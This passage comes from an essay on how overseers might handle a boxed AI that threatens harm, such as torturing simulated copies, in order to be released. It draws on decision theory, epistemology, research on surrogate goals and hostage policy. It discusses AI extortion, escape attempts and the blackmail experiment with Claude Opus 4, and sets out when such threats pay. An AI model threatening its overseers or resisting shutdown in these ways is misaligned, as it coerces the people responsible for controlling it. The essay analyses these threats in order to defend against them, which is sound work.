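before counting its ordinary costs. The two cancel if *a* and *b* are exactly equal, which would be the case if the threat gave no information about what would follow from either answer. But it usually gives a little. With 10^25 people at stake, even a difference of one in 10^20 between *a* and *b* is worth 100,000 lives. Yudkowsky saw this difficulty. The many possible gods cancel out in Pascal's original wager because all the rewards are infinite, he thought, but finite stakes leave small differences that can dominate everything else.

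In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) nevertheless thinks there are good arguments that paying the mugger doesn't have higher expected utility than refusing. The case for refusing is stronger when an AI system demands its release. The mugger gets only five dollars, but a released system gets access to more computers after threatening mass torture to get its way. If the system can already make enormous numbers of people suffer while it is confined, it can presumably do at least as much after its release.

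This gives the overseer a reason to think that *b* is larger than *a*. Suppose *a*, the chance that refusing leads to 10^25 deaths, is one in 10^16, and *b*, the chance that release leads to as many, is one in 10^15. The expected deaths are then one billion from refusing and ten billion from release. Raising the number of victims doesn't help the system, because it raises both figures by the same factor.

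The argument is weaker for small demands, because an extra hour gives a system some opportunity to do harm, but much less than release would. It is also doubtful that anyone can compare two probabilities this small. An overseer who estimates *a* at one in 10^16 could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand, which is enough to reverse the result.

In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel draws a more general lesson from Beckstead and Thomas's paradox. He argues that people lived without formal decision theory for almost all of history and can reasonably put it aside where it gives absurd results. This leaves open how to recognise those cases. But since Beckstead and Thomas have shown that every theory has a serious drawback, an overseer can't be expected to find a theory without one before refusing.

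### Can you dismiss an argument you can't answer?

Refusing without a full answer can feel like cheating. Philosophers have studied a similar problem since 1972, when Saul Kripke presented what is now known as the dogmatism paradox in a lecture at Cambridge. It goes roughly as follows:

1. If you know that something is true, any evidence against it is misleading.
2. You can work this out, so you know that any such evidence would mislead you.
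3. You don't want to lose a true belief.
4. So you should resolve now to ignore all future evidence against anything you know.

The conclusion looks absurd. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, you know that your car is in the car park, and then a reliable colleague reports seeing a car just like it towed away. By Kripke's reasoning, you could dismiss the report, then a phone call from the towing company, and finally the empty parking space.

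Gilbert Harman's widely accepted solution is that new evidence can change what you know. Once you have heard your colleague's report, you may no longer know where your car is, so you no longer know that the report is misleading. But Kripke was asking about a resolution made in advance, and he pointed out that Harman's solution doesn't stop a quick-thinking dogmatist from avoiding the evidence altogether. According to *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016), Kripke later added that the dogmatic strategy is sometimes rational.

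It can be practical. The same paper describes Bill, who has to jump from the thirteenth floor of a burning building and thinks he can do it only if he keeps believing he has the nerve. He decides not to estimate the height or think about his fear of heights.

An overseer deciding whether to listen to a system's arguments mainly needs to consider the drawbacks of listening. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that gathering more evidence before a decision maximises expected value, provided that gathering it has almost no drawbacks. A conversation with a system that is trying to frighten the overseer doesn't meet that condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes an auditor who expects to be given a biased list of facts and ignores it because of what they know about how it was compiled. Similarly, an overseer knows that a system trying to win its release chooses its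 arguments for that purpose.

### Why a flawless-looking argument may be weak evidence

In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Fantl defends dismissing some arguments even after hearing them out. He calls an argument "apparently flawless" if you have spent a reasonable time on it, find every step compelling and can't say where it goes wrong. A trick proof that 1 equals 0 may fit this description, and so may Zeno's arguments that nothing moves. Nobody thinks you have to doubt arithmetic just because you haven't yet noticed that one line of the proof divides by zero.

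More controversially, Fantl extends this to ethics, politics and religion. On disputed subjects, clever people work hard to build persuasive arguments for each side, often with methods that a layperson can't assess. So you can expect to meet apparently flawless arguments against some of the things you know. Since meeting one is unsurprising, it is weak evidence that you were wrong. Fantl asks which would be the greater miracle, that a well-supported belief is false or that someone clever has devised a misleading argument you can't fault.

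He thinks this works best for amateurs. Someone who has never studied statistics shouldn't be surprised if a statistical argument fools them, whereas an expert who can't find the flaw has more reason to worry. Few overseers are experts on self-locating belief or decision theory, but they may know, from a subject they understand better, that their system hasn't passed the tests required for release.

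Fantl doesn't think knowledge always survives contrary evidence. If you only just qualified as knowing something, a little contrary evidence can destroy that knowledge, and surprising evidence counts for more than evidence you expected.

In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a reviewer of Fantl's *The Limitations of the Open Mind* agrees that people can keep some beliefs in the face of arguments they can't fault, but thinks Fantl has the wrong explanation. A layperson who can't answer a logician's case for true contradictions can rely on the fact that most other logicians reject it. Without such support, being an amateur should also make you doubt your original reasons. The reviewer imagines an expert and a novice who both know something and then meet the same apparently flawless counterargument. On Fantl's view, the expert might lose her knowledge while the novice, who understands less, keeps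 his, which the reviewer thinks can't be right.

The objection is a good one, and it matters here because experts disagree about several steps of a copy threat. But they agree much more about how to respond than about the reasons. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the essayist Scott Alexander lists the simulation argument and Pascal's mugging among ideas he has never heard anyone coherently refute. He has also never met anyone who fully accepts them and lives accordingly.

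Alexander learned to distrust convincing arguments by reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes. Velikovsky seemed obviously right, then the rebuttals did, then the rebuttals of the rebuttals. The cycle ended when Alexander read other fringe historians, who were almost as persuasive and contradicted one another. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments in this field and decided to accept the views of professional archaeologists.

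His reasoning is a simple application of probability. If false arguments convince you as often as true ones, being convinced is no evidence that an argument is true. So the better a system is at arguing for any conclusion, true or false, the less its arguments should change your mind. Suppose an overseer starts with a credence of 1 in 1,000 that conceding is right. A system can produce a convincing case for conceding 95 percent of the time if conceding is right, and 90 percent of the time if it is wrong. Hearing a convincing case should then raise the overseer's credence only to about 1 in 950. If the system could produce one just 5 percent of the time when conceding was wrong, the credence should rise to about 1 in 54.

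This applies to persuasiveness, not to checkable facts. If the system reports that a server is overheating, an overseer can read the thermometer.

### What if the warning is true?

People who habitually dismiss convincing arguments will sometimes dismiss a correct one. Suppose a system reports that its developer's experiments are causing real suffering in digital minds. The claim might sound as strange as a copy threat and rest on equally difficult philosophy, but it could be true. Alexander accepts this drawback. He thinks that people without his habit are more likely to become terrorists or fall for quack medicine, but that only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. The reviewer of Fantl's book makes a similar complaint about "ostrich epistemology", the reviewer's term for acquiring knowledge and then hiding from anything that might correct it.

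Overseers can refuse the demand and pass the argument on to people with more time and expertise, an option that Fantl's amateur and Alexander's reader are not usually thought to need. Alexander says that he would nod at a good argument about the Bronze Age without admitting "even the slightest possibility" that it was right. An overseer doesn't have to go that far, and can think the argument might be correct, record it accurately and still leave the system where it is.

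Passing the argument on to others does less harm to a true warning than to a threat. A sound argument about digital suffering will still be sound next week, after a philosopher and an engineer have examined it, whereas a threat works best on one frightened person who has to decide immediately. The reviewer's point about experts also supports passing the argument on, because experts can back the overseer's refusal with knowledge that an amateur lacks.

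If simulated minds are suffering now, delay prolongs their suffering while experts deliberate, and the experts may still get the answer wrong. But even a true warning rarely requires the remedy the system demands. If there may be minds in distress on a company's processors, its engineers can pause the experiment and look for them without releasing the system that gave the warning.

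## When a policy of refusal removes the reason to threaten

If a system can foresee that an overseer will refuse its demands whatever it threatens, it may have no reason to make the threat, and the overseer then never has to wonder whether they are a copy. How well this works depends on how much the threatener loses when a threat fails, which may be almost nothing for a threat based on simulated copies.

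### When does a threat pay?

Let *c* now stand for the probability that the target concedes. The threatener gains *G* from a concession, loses *K* by carrying out the threat after a refusal, and spends *F* on making the threat in either case. Its expected profit is

*c* × *G* − (1 − *c*) × *K* − *F*

so the threat pays only if

*c* > (*K* + *F*)/(*G* + *K*)

In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Tobias Baumann imagines that Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500 to press. She threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. If making the threat costs nothing, it pays only if the chance that Bob concedes is above 500/1,500, or one third. If Alice also had to spend $100 on preparations, the threshold would be 40 percent. Bob can deter her without always refusing, as long as she thinks he would refuse more than two times in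 three.

An overseer's position is much worse than Bob's. A system with ambitions of its own could gain an enormous amount from release, and punishing a refusal would take only some computing time. If *K* is a millionth of *G* and *F* is zero, the threshold is about a one-in-a-million chance of conceding. An overseer who would refuse 999 times in 1,000 is still a thousand times too likely to concede. Real people are probably less firm than that, given how often gatekeepers in the AI Box games released the player acting as the AI.

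The formula also assumes that the threatener follows through. A system that has made no copies has nothing to carry out, so *K* is zero and *F* covers only the writing of a few lines of text. Any real chance of a concession then makes the threat worth trying, including on other people. If 1,000 overseers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of conceding, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one will.

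Refusing still keeps the system contained each time. But when failure is free, a reputation for refusing does little to prevent the next threat.

### Giving the threat a cost

Yudkowsky's answer to Armstrong's boxed-AI story was that he always presses the reset button in situations like this, so he will never find himself in one. He meant that a system able to simulate him would predict the reset and have no reason to make the threat. He wasn't claiming that a quick reset would save the copies, since the system might already have tortured them.

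Switching the system off after a failed threat adds to *K* in the formula. Let *D* be what the system loses by being switched off. If its other losses are negligible, the threat is worth making only if *c* is greater than *D*/(*G* + *D*).

| Value to the system of staying on, compared with release | Threat pays if the chance of concession is above |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| One thousandth | 0.1% |
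| One tenth | 9% |
| The same | 50% |

Baumann's example works the same way when Bob gets a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If Bob is certain to press it after Alice presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 instead of $500, and her threshold rises from 33 to 71 percent. Unlike Bob's button, switching off the system can also stop it from trying the same threat on the next overseer.

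The table also shows where a policy of refusal is weak. A system that expects its operators to shut it down anyway has little to lose by making a threat. Claude Opus 4 was in that position in Anthropic's blackmail experiment. Some systems may not value staying on at all. A model that produces a copy threat because it is continuing a familiar story isn't weighing consequences, so no policy will deter it.

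Baumann also discusses an AI that needs an internet connection to take over the world. It demands one from an engineer and threatens to kill him if it later takes over some other way. Baumann thinks the threat clearly fails if the engineer can destroy the AI, unless a later version of the same system might carry it out. He suspects that a superintelligence could make most people give in if they hadn't prepared.

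A shutdown policy must also be believable. Stopping a valuable system is expensive, and the apparent threat may turn out to be a line of fiction, so a system might reasonably guess that a tired overseer would not shut it down.

### Refusing after the threat has arrived

Deterrence sometimes fails, and someone makes the threat anyway. A policy of refusal is valuable only if the overseer would still refuse in that case, and it is controversial whether doing so is rational.

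Soares and Fallenstein examine the question in Counterfactual Blackmail, the computer-virus case mentioned earlier. The researcher can again predict the stock-trading AI perfectly from its source code. His virus would crash the market and cost both of them at least $150 million. Once he releases it, it can be stopped only if the trader pays $100 million within a day. He is very cautious, so he will release the virus only if he is quite sure the trader will pay.

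Suppose the trader learns that the researcher has released the virus. A trader that follows causal decision theory pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher released the virus because he foresaw this. A trader that uses updateless choice compares policies instead. A policy of paying leads to a loss of $100 million, while a policy of refusing leads to no loss, because the researcher foresees the refusal and doesn't release the virus. This trader would therefore refuse even if it received a demand.

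A causal trader can see the problem in advance, and before the researcher obtains its code, it would gladly pay to bind itself to refusing. But Soares and Fallenstein show that it won't bind itself if the researcher already has the code. In their Retro Blackmail case, the trader can rewrite itself after the researcher has copied its original code but before he decides whether to release the virus. A causal trader reasons that rewriting itself now can't change what the old code implies, and would only leave it worse off if the virus came. It might even pay up to $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

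Overseers could face a similar problem. If a system's information about a laboratory's staff comes from old records, a new policy of refusal won't deter it from making threats until it learns about the policy.

When the predictor is perfect, refusing seems to have no downside. *Functional Decision Theory* includes a case in which the predictor makes mistakes. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim $1 million if it came out. She has a program that, once started, will publish the information unless the victim sends her $1,000. She can't stop the program herself, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

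Causal and evidential reasoners both pay. Functional decision theory, the rule that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, tells people to ask which output of their decision procedure would have the best results, given that an accurate predictor has worked out the same output. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from a refuser 0.09 percent of the time. Someone disposed to pay always gets the letter and loses $1,000. Someone disposed to refuse loses

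0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900

on average. The theory therefore recommends refusing, even to a person who is holding the letter, knows that the blackmailer made a mistake and is about to lose $1 million.

The verdict flips at an error rate of 0.1 percent. (The paper has the agent paying at 0.011 percent, which is probably a misprint for 0.11 percent, since refusing would cost only $110 on average at the lower rate.)

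The same comparison can favor refusing even the small demands that earlier looked hard to refuse. In that example, an overseer who cared about everyone's total welfare expected a loss of 100 lifetimes from refusing, eight from granting an extra hour and 800 million from release. Suppose the system predicts an overseer's policy correctly with probability *a*, and threatens only overseers it predicts will concede. A refuser loses 100 × (1 − *a*) on average, and someone who would grant the hour loses 8 × *a*. Refusing is better if *a* is above 100/108, or about 93 percent. If the demand is for release, refusing is better at practically any level of accuracy.

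These results depend on the system having a reason to avoid failed threats. If it has none, it may threaten overseers whether or not they would concede, and refusing the extra hour then needs a different justification. The prospect of repeated threats could provide one. If the system would give up after one refusal but return after each concession, the harm from conceding would reach 104 lifetimes at the 13th extra hour, compared with 100 from refusing once.

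### The case against refusing

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper. He published criticisms from his report in *On Functional Decision Theory*.

Schwarz thinks the theory's advice on blackmail is insane. Suppose an indiscretion would ruin you if it became public, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. You know you will never face a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone else. The theory tells you to refuse because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz asks how that is relevant to someone who has already been blackmailed, for whom "not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

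Schwarz also questions whether refusers do better. Among people who have received a blackmail letter, those who pay do far better. Refusers do better only if we also count the letters they never received. Schwarz accepts that this can be a sensible way to count, but it applies to the different question of what sort of agent an engineer should build.

William MacAskill makes a related objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which you should choose the best option if you know for certain what each one will bring. In his example, a predictor has simulated you choosing between two boxes. Taking the right box costs $100. The left box is free, but it contains a bomb if the predictor expected you to go right. You know there is a bomb in the left box, and you will never face another predictor. MacAskill points out that, under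 functional decision theory, you should still take the left box and burn to death, because if your decision procedure chose left, the simulation would have chosen left too and there would be no bomb.

The theory has been better received since Schwarz's review. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), published in *The Journal of Philosophy*, presented it as a solution to counterexamples to both causal and evidential decision theory.

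The objections are strong when someone is alone, certain of the harm and sure that nobody will learn from their choice. None of this is true of an overseer. They don't know that any copies exist, and the next system may well learn how they answered. A causal reasoner can therefore count the effect of refusing on future threats like any other consequence.

Critics of the theory can also support binding yourself in advance. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, says it is uncontroversial that you should commit yourself to taking one box if you can do so before the prediction. Your later self then carries out the plan without making a decision. An overseer who cannot grant a demand alone is in much the same position, whichever theory is right.

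Schwarz warns against assuming that a fixed disposition always helps. In his "Newcomb's Revenge", a demon puts $1 million in a box only for people who would take *both* boxes in the original problem, so anyone who has committed to taking one box in that problem loses out. Similarly, a system might punish overseers who have promised to refuse, as an example to others. We can't prove that promising to refuse is safer without knowing whether such systems are more common than those that target people who might comply. But a system trying to get something has an obvious reason to focus on people who might give it.

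Schwarz suggests changing what people care about. Someone proud enough to prefer being ruined along with a blackmailer over submitting will refuse even if they consider only what their choice would cause. An overseer who would be ashamed to betray the job may be as hard to extort as one who understands decision theory thoroughly.

### Who commits first?

An overseer can gain by committing to refuse, but a system can use the same tactic and commit to punishing refusal. *Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007) illustrates the danger with a small game. Row chooses the top or bottom row, Col chooses the left or right column, and each cell gives Row's payoff followed by Col's.

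| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Top is always better for Row, so Col expects it and plays left, and Row gets 1. But if Row can convince Col that he is bound to play bottom, Col does better to play right, and Row gets 2. Col would like to bind herself to left, which secures her 3. If Row binds himself to bottom and Col binds herself to left without either finding out about the other's commitment, both get nothing.

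If an overseer has sworn to refuse and a system has bound itself to punish refusal, the punishment could follow. Each side therefore has a reason to commit before the other does, perhaps before it has thought carefully. Committing early often looks like an advantage in a contest over a threat, though Harrenstein and colleagues show that early commitment isn't always an advantage.

A commitment can influence only someone who knows about it, so an overseer has a reason not to read a system's proof that it must carry out its threat. The overseer is better off if the system can't commit, and refusing to read the proof gives the system less reason to try. The system might say that it has also committed to punishing anyone who refuses to look, but the overseer would need a reason to believe that and could decline to examine the evidence for it too.

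Baumann finds no obvious winner even between two agents that can read each other's source code. The threatener may give up because it foresees that the target will refuse. It is just as plausible that the threatener visibly commits to carrying out the threat and the target gives in.

Baumann reports an argument that when only one side can predict the other, the *worse* predictor benefits. Suppose a system can foresee exactly what an overseer will do, but the overseer can't see inside the system. Only the overseer's commitment is then visible to the other side, so the overseer can in effect move first and the system has to adapt.

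A policy of refusal can help human overseers deter threats, but a system that can recognize a sincere commitment can also recognize an insincere one. It can predict whether the overseer is likely to give in after an hour of pressure. Current models don't predict individuals nearly that well, so they may not detect a private resolution. A system can more easily take a rule into account if it can read the rule and no single person is able to make the concession.

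### Conceding with a calculated probability

Always refusing can be harmful when threateners make mistakes or disagree about what is fair. One proposed alternative is to concede as often as possible without letting the threatener profit.

The idea comes from the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, which leaves both with nothing. Suppose you think $5 each is fair, but the other player offers you $4 and keeps $6. If you accept slightly less than five times in six, you still get $4 most of the time, but the other player averages slightly less than $5 and would have done better with a fair offer.

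Applied to threats, the rule is to concede with a probability just below (*K* + *F*)/(*G* + *K*). Bob would pay Alice in slightly less than a third of cases. She would then lose a little on average by threatening him, and in almost a third of cases he would avoid losing everything.

For an overseer, the same rule almost rules out conceding. If *K* is a millionth of *G*, the permitted chance of conceding is about one in a million. Even that is too high when the demand is for release. If release carries an expected loss of 800 million lifetimes, a one-in-a-million chance of conceding carries an expected loss of 800, eight times the 100 expected from refusing. Overseers also don't know what a system would gain from release or lose by carrying out a punishment, and the proposal's advice in that case is to refuse.

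A stronger deterrent is not a reason to concede more often. If the risk of being switched off raises the system's threshold to 9 percent, an overseer could concede 8 percent of the time without making threats worthwhile for the system. But an 8 percent chance of releasing a dangerous system is far too high. The chance of conceding must stay below the threshold to deter threats, and overseers may have good reasons to keep it much lower.

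### Redirecting the threat to a harmless target

Surrogate goals are meant to make a threat harmless instead of preventing it. Suppose Bob has an AI agent that negotiates for him, and Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking his business unless the agent gives up a market. Bob could instruct the agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the adverts. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she follows through, Bob's business is unharmed.

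Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can treat ordinary threats and threats to burn money alike. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with two equally expensive threats, one of each kind. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner buys a listing in its directory. In the other version of that scenario, the company threatens to burn its own money.

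The team compared four methods:

- a prompt that explains surrogate goals and asks the model to adopt one
- fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the desired responses
- a three-step procedure, in which the model first detects a money-burning threat, then translates it into the ordinary kind, and finally responds to the translation in a fresh conversation
- the same procedure with a model specially trained to translate

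Fine-tuning made the models' responses to the two kinds of threat most alike, with the three-step procedure a close second. The simple prompt did much worse. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. In situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning.

These results come from models of the GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, in written scenarios with only two possible answers. In preliminary tests, some models seemed never to give in to threats, so the team changed the instructions to get more varied behaviour. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, until the team instructed them not to.

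Surrogate goals would do little to help a human overseer. Nobody can decide to care as much about a processor running empty loops as about people in agony, and the system making the threat would have to believe they did. More importantly, Oesterheld and colleagues want to reduce the harm done when a threat fails, and their method deliberately leaves the chance of conceding unchanged. An overseer mainly needs to prevent the harm done by successful threats. The method might suit negotiations between AI agents, where threats against simulated people could one day be a real danger.

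### Threats, offers and warnings

A policy of refusing threats requires some way to recognise them. "Give me another hour and I'll finish the vaccine design" and "give me another hour or I'll torture your copies" are both conditional statements about what the system will do. The usual distinction depends on a baseline, meaning what would have happened otherwise:

- An offer proposes to make both sides better off than the baseline.
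- A threat proposes to make the target worse off than the baseline unless the threatener gets something.
- A warning reports a harm that the speaker isn't proposing to cause for gain, such as "if you stop this process now, you will corrupt the database".

Choosing the baseline is difficult. Baumann considers defining it as what someone would have done if they were maximising their own utility. But a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency then counts as extortion, because a complete egoist wouldn't have helped, and most people think such a law is legitimate. Baumann suggests the difference between such laws and extortion is mainly practical, since the average person benefits from the laws and would be worse off if extortion were widespread.

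Suppose a system starts torturing a billion simulated people and then offers to stop in return for its release. The offer would improve the situation as it stands, but compared with the situation before the torture began, it is a threat that the system has already started to carry out. Whether to treat it as a trade or as extortion depends on why the system began. If it was running the simulations for its own purposes and would have run them whatever anyone offered, stopping them is something it can trade. If it began in order to have something to bargain with, releasing it rewards extortion.

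An overseer can't see a system's motives, and a system that knows the policy has an incentive to disguise them. It could start the harm first and invent a reason afterwards, or present a threat as a prediction about what some other AI will do. A rule that depends on the wording of a message is therefore easy to evade. It is safer to base the rule on the concession sought, so that nobody releases a system, extends its running time or hides a log entry because the system says harm will otherwise follow.

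Overseers who follow this rule would sometimes turn down a fair trade. The rule need not suppress warnings, since overseers can still pass them on to experts. The shutdown policy is more likely to suppress them, because operators who switch off any system that mentions suffering copies also punish honest reports of suffering. A system that learns this has a reason not to report it.

### A threat that nobody has sent

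Roko's basilisk is an imagined future AI that punishes people who knew it could exist and didn't help to create it. It is an extreme case of deterrence because the threatener doesn't exist yet and has sent no message, so its supposed victims have to work out the threat for themselves.

Roko Mijic posted the idea on LessWrong on 23 July 2010. According to a later account by Rob Bensinger, Roko meant it as an argument against building such an AI. He also reported that someone had had nightmares about it. Yudkowsky reacted angrily, removed the post and banned discussion of the subject on the site for five years. He rejected the argument, but he didn't want other readers to obsess over it, and he worried that some variant might work. The ban probably drew far more attention to the idea than the post alone would have. Other accounts dismiss the stories of panicking readers as exaggerated, so it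 is hard to know how many people the idea frightened.

The argument has the same gap as a copy threat, because once people have helped or not helped, the AI gains nothing by punishing them. Yudkowsky made this point about a benevolent AI. A defender of the argument can reply that an updateless AI might punish anyway, because a policy of punishing would have been useful if people had foreseen it. The same reasoning supports refusing blackmail after the letter has arrived, but here it favors the threatener.

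The potential victims of a future AI's threat are in a strong position because they act first. The AI can later find out what they did, but they can't inspect a mind that nobody has built. Yudkowsky argued that this kind of blackmail would need knowledge of the future agent that humans don't have. If people ignore the threat, the AI gains nothing from a policy of punishing them and has no reason to adopt one.

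They also have no reason to single out this AI from all the others they could imagine. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that Ziz LaSota, associated with a group called the Zizians, had been preoccupied with the basilisk. LaSota had written on her blog that she came to believe a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her if she kept trying to save the world. The AIs she feared would punish people for getting in the way, whereas Roko's AI punishes people for not helping it. Nobody had sent either threat, and no course of action would satisfy every AI that a frightened person can imagine.

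## What has happened when institutions refused to concede

Governments have promised for more than fifty years not to give in to kidnappers, and some now forbid ransom payments to hackers. Their experience gives some support to the idea that concessions encourage more threats. It gives less support to the idea that promising to refuse prevents threats, partly because so many governments have promised to refuse and then paid.

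### Selten's kidnapper

The game theorist Reinhard Selten published a model of kidnapping in 1976, which Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping model*, set out and extend. A kidnapper takes a hostage and demands a ransom *D*, and the family offers an amount *C*. Killing the hostage gains the kidnapper nothing, so the family could ignore a threat from someone who was perfectly rational. Selten therefore assumes that the kidnapper may kill in anger if the offer is too low, with probability

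*a* × (1 − *C*/*D*)

where *a* is between 0 and 1. Paying in full removes this danger, and offering nothing leads to a killing with probability *a*.

Let *W* be the family's loss if the hostage dies, *q* the chance that the police catch the kidnapper, and *X* what the kidnapper loses if they catch him after he has released the hostage. The police return the ransom to the family if they catch him. The largest demand the family will meet in full is then

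*aW* / ((1 + *a*)(1 − *q*))

and kidnapping pays only if

*aW*/(1 + *a*) > *qX*

Suppose *a* is one half, *W* is $3 million and *q* is 20 percent. The kidnapper demands $1.25 million, and kidnapping pays unless getting caught would cost him more than $5 million. If *q* rises to 50 percent, he demands $2 million, because the family is now more likely to get its money back. But a loss of just over $2 million from getting caught is then enough to deter him.

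The family pays because the kidnapper seems irrational, which is the last of Ellsberg's four ways to make a threat believable. In the model, this works even when the chance of a killing is small. If *a* is only 1 percent and *q* is 20 percent, the most he can get is about $37,000.

In Selten's model of kidnapping, the family pays because it has one relative to save and no reason to think about future hostages. But if the kidnapper knew that the family *couldn't* pay, he would expect only losses and wouldn't take a hostage. A ban on ransoms relies on this reasoning.

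Iqbal and colleagues add that a kidnapper's chance of being caught may depend on whether he releases or kills the hostage. If releasing the hostage makes capture more likely, killing can become the rational choice.

### When does a pledge deter?

In *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, Lapan and Sandler (1988) asked when a government would want to commit in advance to refusing to concede. Sandler and Arce (2003) describe the 1988 model in *Terrorism & game theory*. The government first decides how much to spend on protection, which affects how often attempts to seize hostages fail. Terrorists then decide whether to make an attempt. If they succeed, the government either concedes or refuses.

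A pledge to refuse stops the attempts only if four conditions hold:

1. The terrorists believe the pledge.
2. The government knows beforehand how much refusing will cost it.
3. The terrorists gain only if they win concessions.
4. Protection is good enough to make attempts to take hostages fail.

Sandler and Arce doubt that any of these holds in practice. The near-perfect protection required would also make the pledge almost unnecessary, because terrorists would rarely have hostages to bargain over.

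A government that pledges to refuse terrorists' demands doesn't know whom they will take hostage. It may make the pledge sincerely and then find that the hostages are people whose deaths it can't accept. Israel had a policy of not negotiating, but in May 1974 it was prepared to trade prisoners for schoolchildren whom terrorists had seized at Maalot. Economists call such a policy *time inconsistent* because it looks best when it is made but no longer does when it has to be carried out. Sandler and Arce think that only something like a constitutional amendment, or a heavy penalty for breaking the pledge, would remove a government's freedom to break it.

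A pledge also fails against people who want publicity or martyrdom, since they can gain even if the government refuses. *K* is then negative in the earlier condition for when a threat is worth making, so the threat can be worth making even if there is no chance of a concession.

### Pledges under pressure

The United States' no-concessions policy grew out of President Nixon's answer to a reporter's question, not a careful review. In March 1973, the Palestinian group Black September took two American diplomats hostage in Khartoum. Its demands included the release of Sirhan Sirhan, who had killed Senator Robert Kennedy. When a reporter asked Nixon about this, he said the government would not give in to blackmail. The captors heard the news on the radio, and hours later they murdered both Americans and a Belgian official.

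*Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018) reviews the policy's results. Jenkins began studying hostage-taking for the RAND Corporation in 1972 and later helped in cases where families or companies paid ransoms. He describes how the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran in the 1980s in return for help freeing Americans held in Lebanon. As individual hostages came home, the groups there kidnapped more people, which gave them a "bank account" of hostages to trade.

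In 2013, the G8 countries pledged not to pay ransoms to terrorist groups. Germany, France and Italy paid millions soon afterwards, according to *Popular Support for the No-Concessions Policy in Terrorist Hostage Takings* (Mertes, Böhm and Hüffmeier, 2024).

The table shows how often kidnappers won concessions, using figures Jenkins takes from a study by Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler. The "concessionaires" are ten countries with a reputation for paying, most of which are also in the European Union.

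| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Concessionaires | 20.2% | 23.8% |

In the earlier period, kidnappers won concessions slightly more often when they held Americans than when they held citizens of countries known for paying. Jenkins suggests that other governments made some of these concessions and that others came from the secret deals over Lebanon. Even after 2001, kidnappers who took Americans won some concession in about one case in ten. Anyone who looked at this record had reason to doubt the pledge not to concede.

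Many kidnappers would not have considered whether the American government made concessions. Jenkins counts 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016 in the Global Terrorism Database. Remote tribal groups or individuals, some of them mentally or emotionally impaired, carried out 18 and probably knew nothing of American policy. Nobody has identified the kidnappers in another 118 cases, but most appear to have been criminals who wanted cash and didn't mind who paid. The policy never stopped families or employers from paying, so kidnappers could believe the government would refuse and still expect a ransom.

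Survey results suggest that public support for refusing to concede can weaken when people learn how refusal harms the current victims. In the first of three studies by Mertes and colleagues, 301 Americans rated their agreement with never conceding to terrorists at an average of 4.96 on a scale from 1 to 7. In later studies, telling people how concessions help hostages increased support for conceding. Nobody's life was at stake in these surveys, so the results are only a rough guide to what a minister would do.

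### Do concessions lead to more kidnappings?

*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) provides the best statistical evidence that concessions encourage more kidnappings. It compares kidnappings of people from three groups of countries: the United States and United Kingdom, the rest of the European Union, and countries it classes as making concessions. Its model estimates how kidnappers' success in winning concessions affected the number of later abductions, while allowing the underlying rate of kidnapping to change at particular dates. Between 2001 and 2013, these successes encouraged an estimated 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings, depending on the group. From 1978 to 2013 as a whole, the estimate was 26 to 57 percent.

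Brandt and colleagues also estimate that the median rate at which terrorists kidnapped American and British citizens would have risen 87 percent if the two governments had not refused to concede. This figure compares two policies and is not an observed fall in kidnappings. Americans suffered 78 kidnappings in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, at least 118 in the 1990s and 48 in the 2000s. That is about eight a year, few enough that one active group could change the trend.

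Other researchers find no sign that refusal protects a country's citizens. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* reports no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens become hostages. Jenkins says it covers 1,185 Western hostages taken between 2001 and 2016. Americans were the largest group, at 225, compared with 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons. Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton reached a similar conclusion in a 2015 study for the US military academy at West Point. They think jihadist groups mostly seize whoever is within reach.

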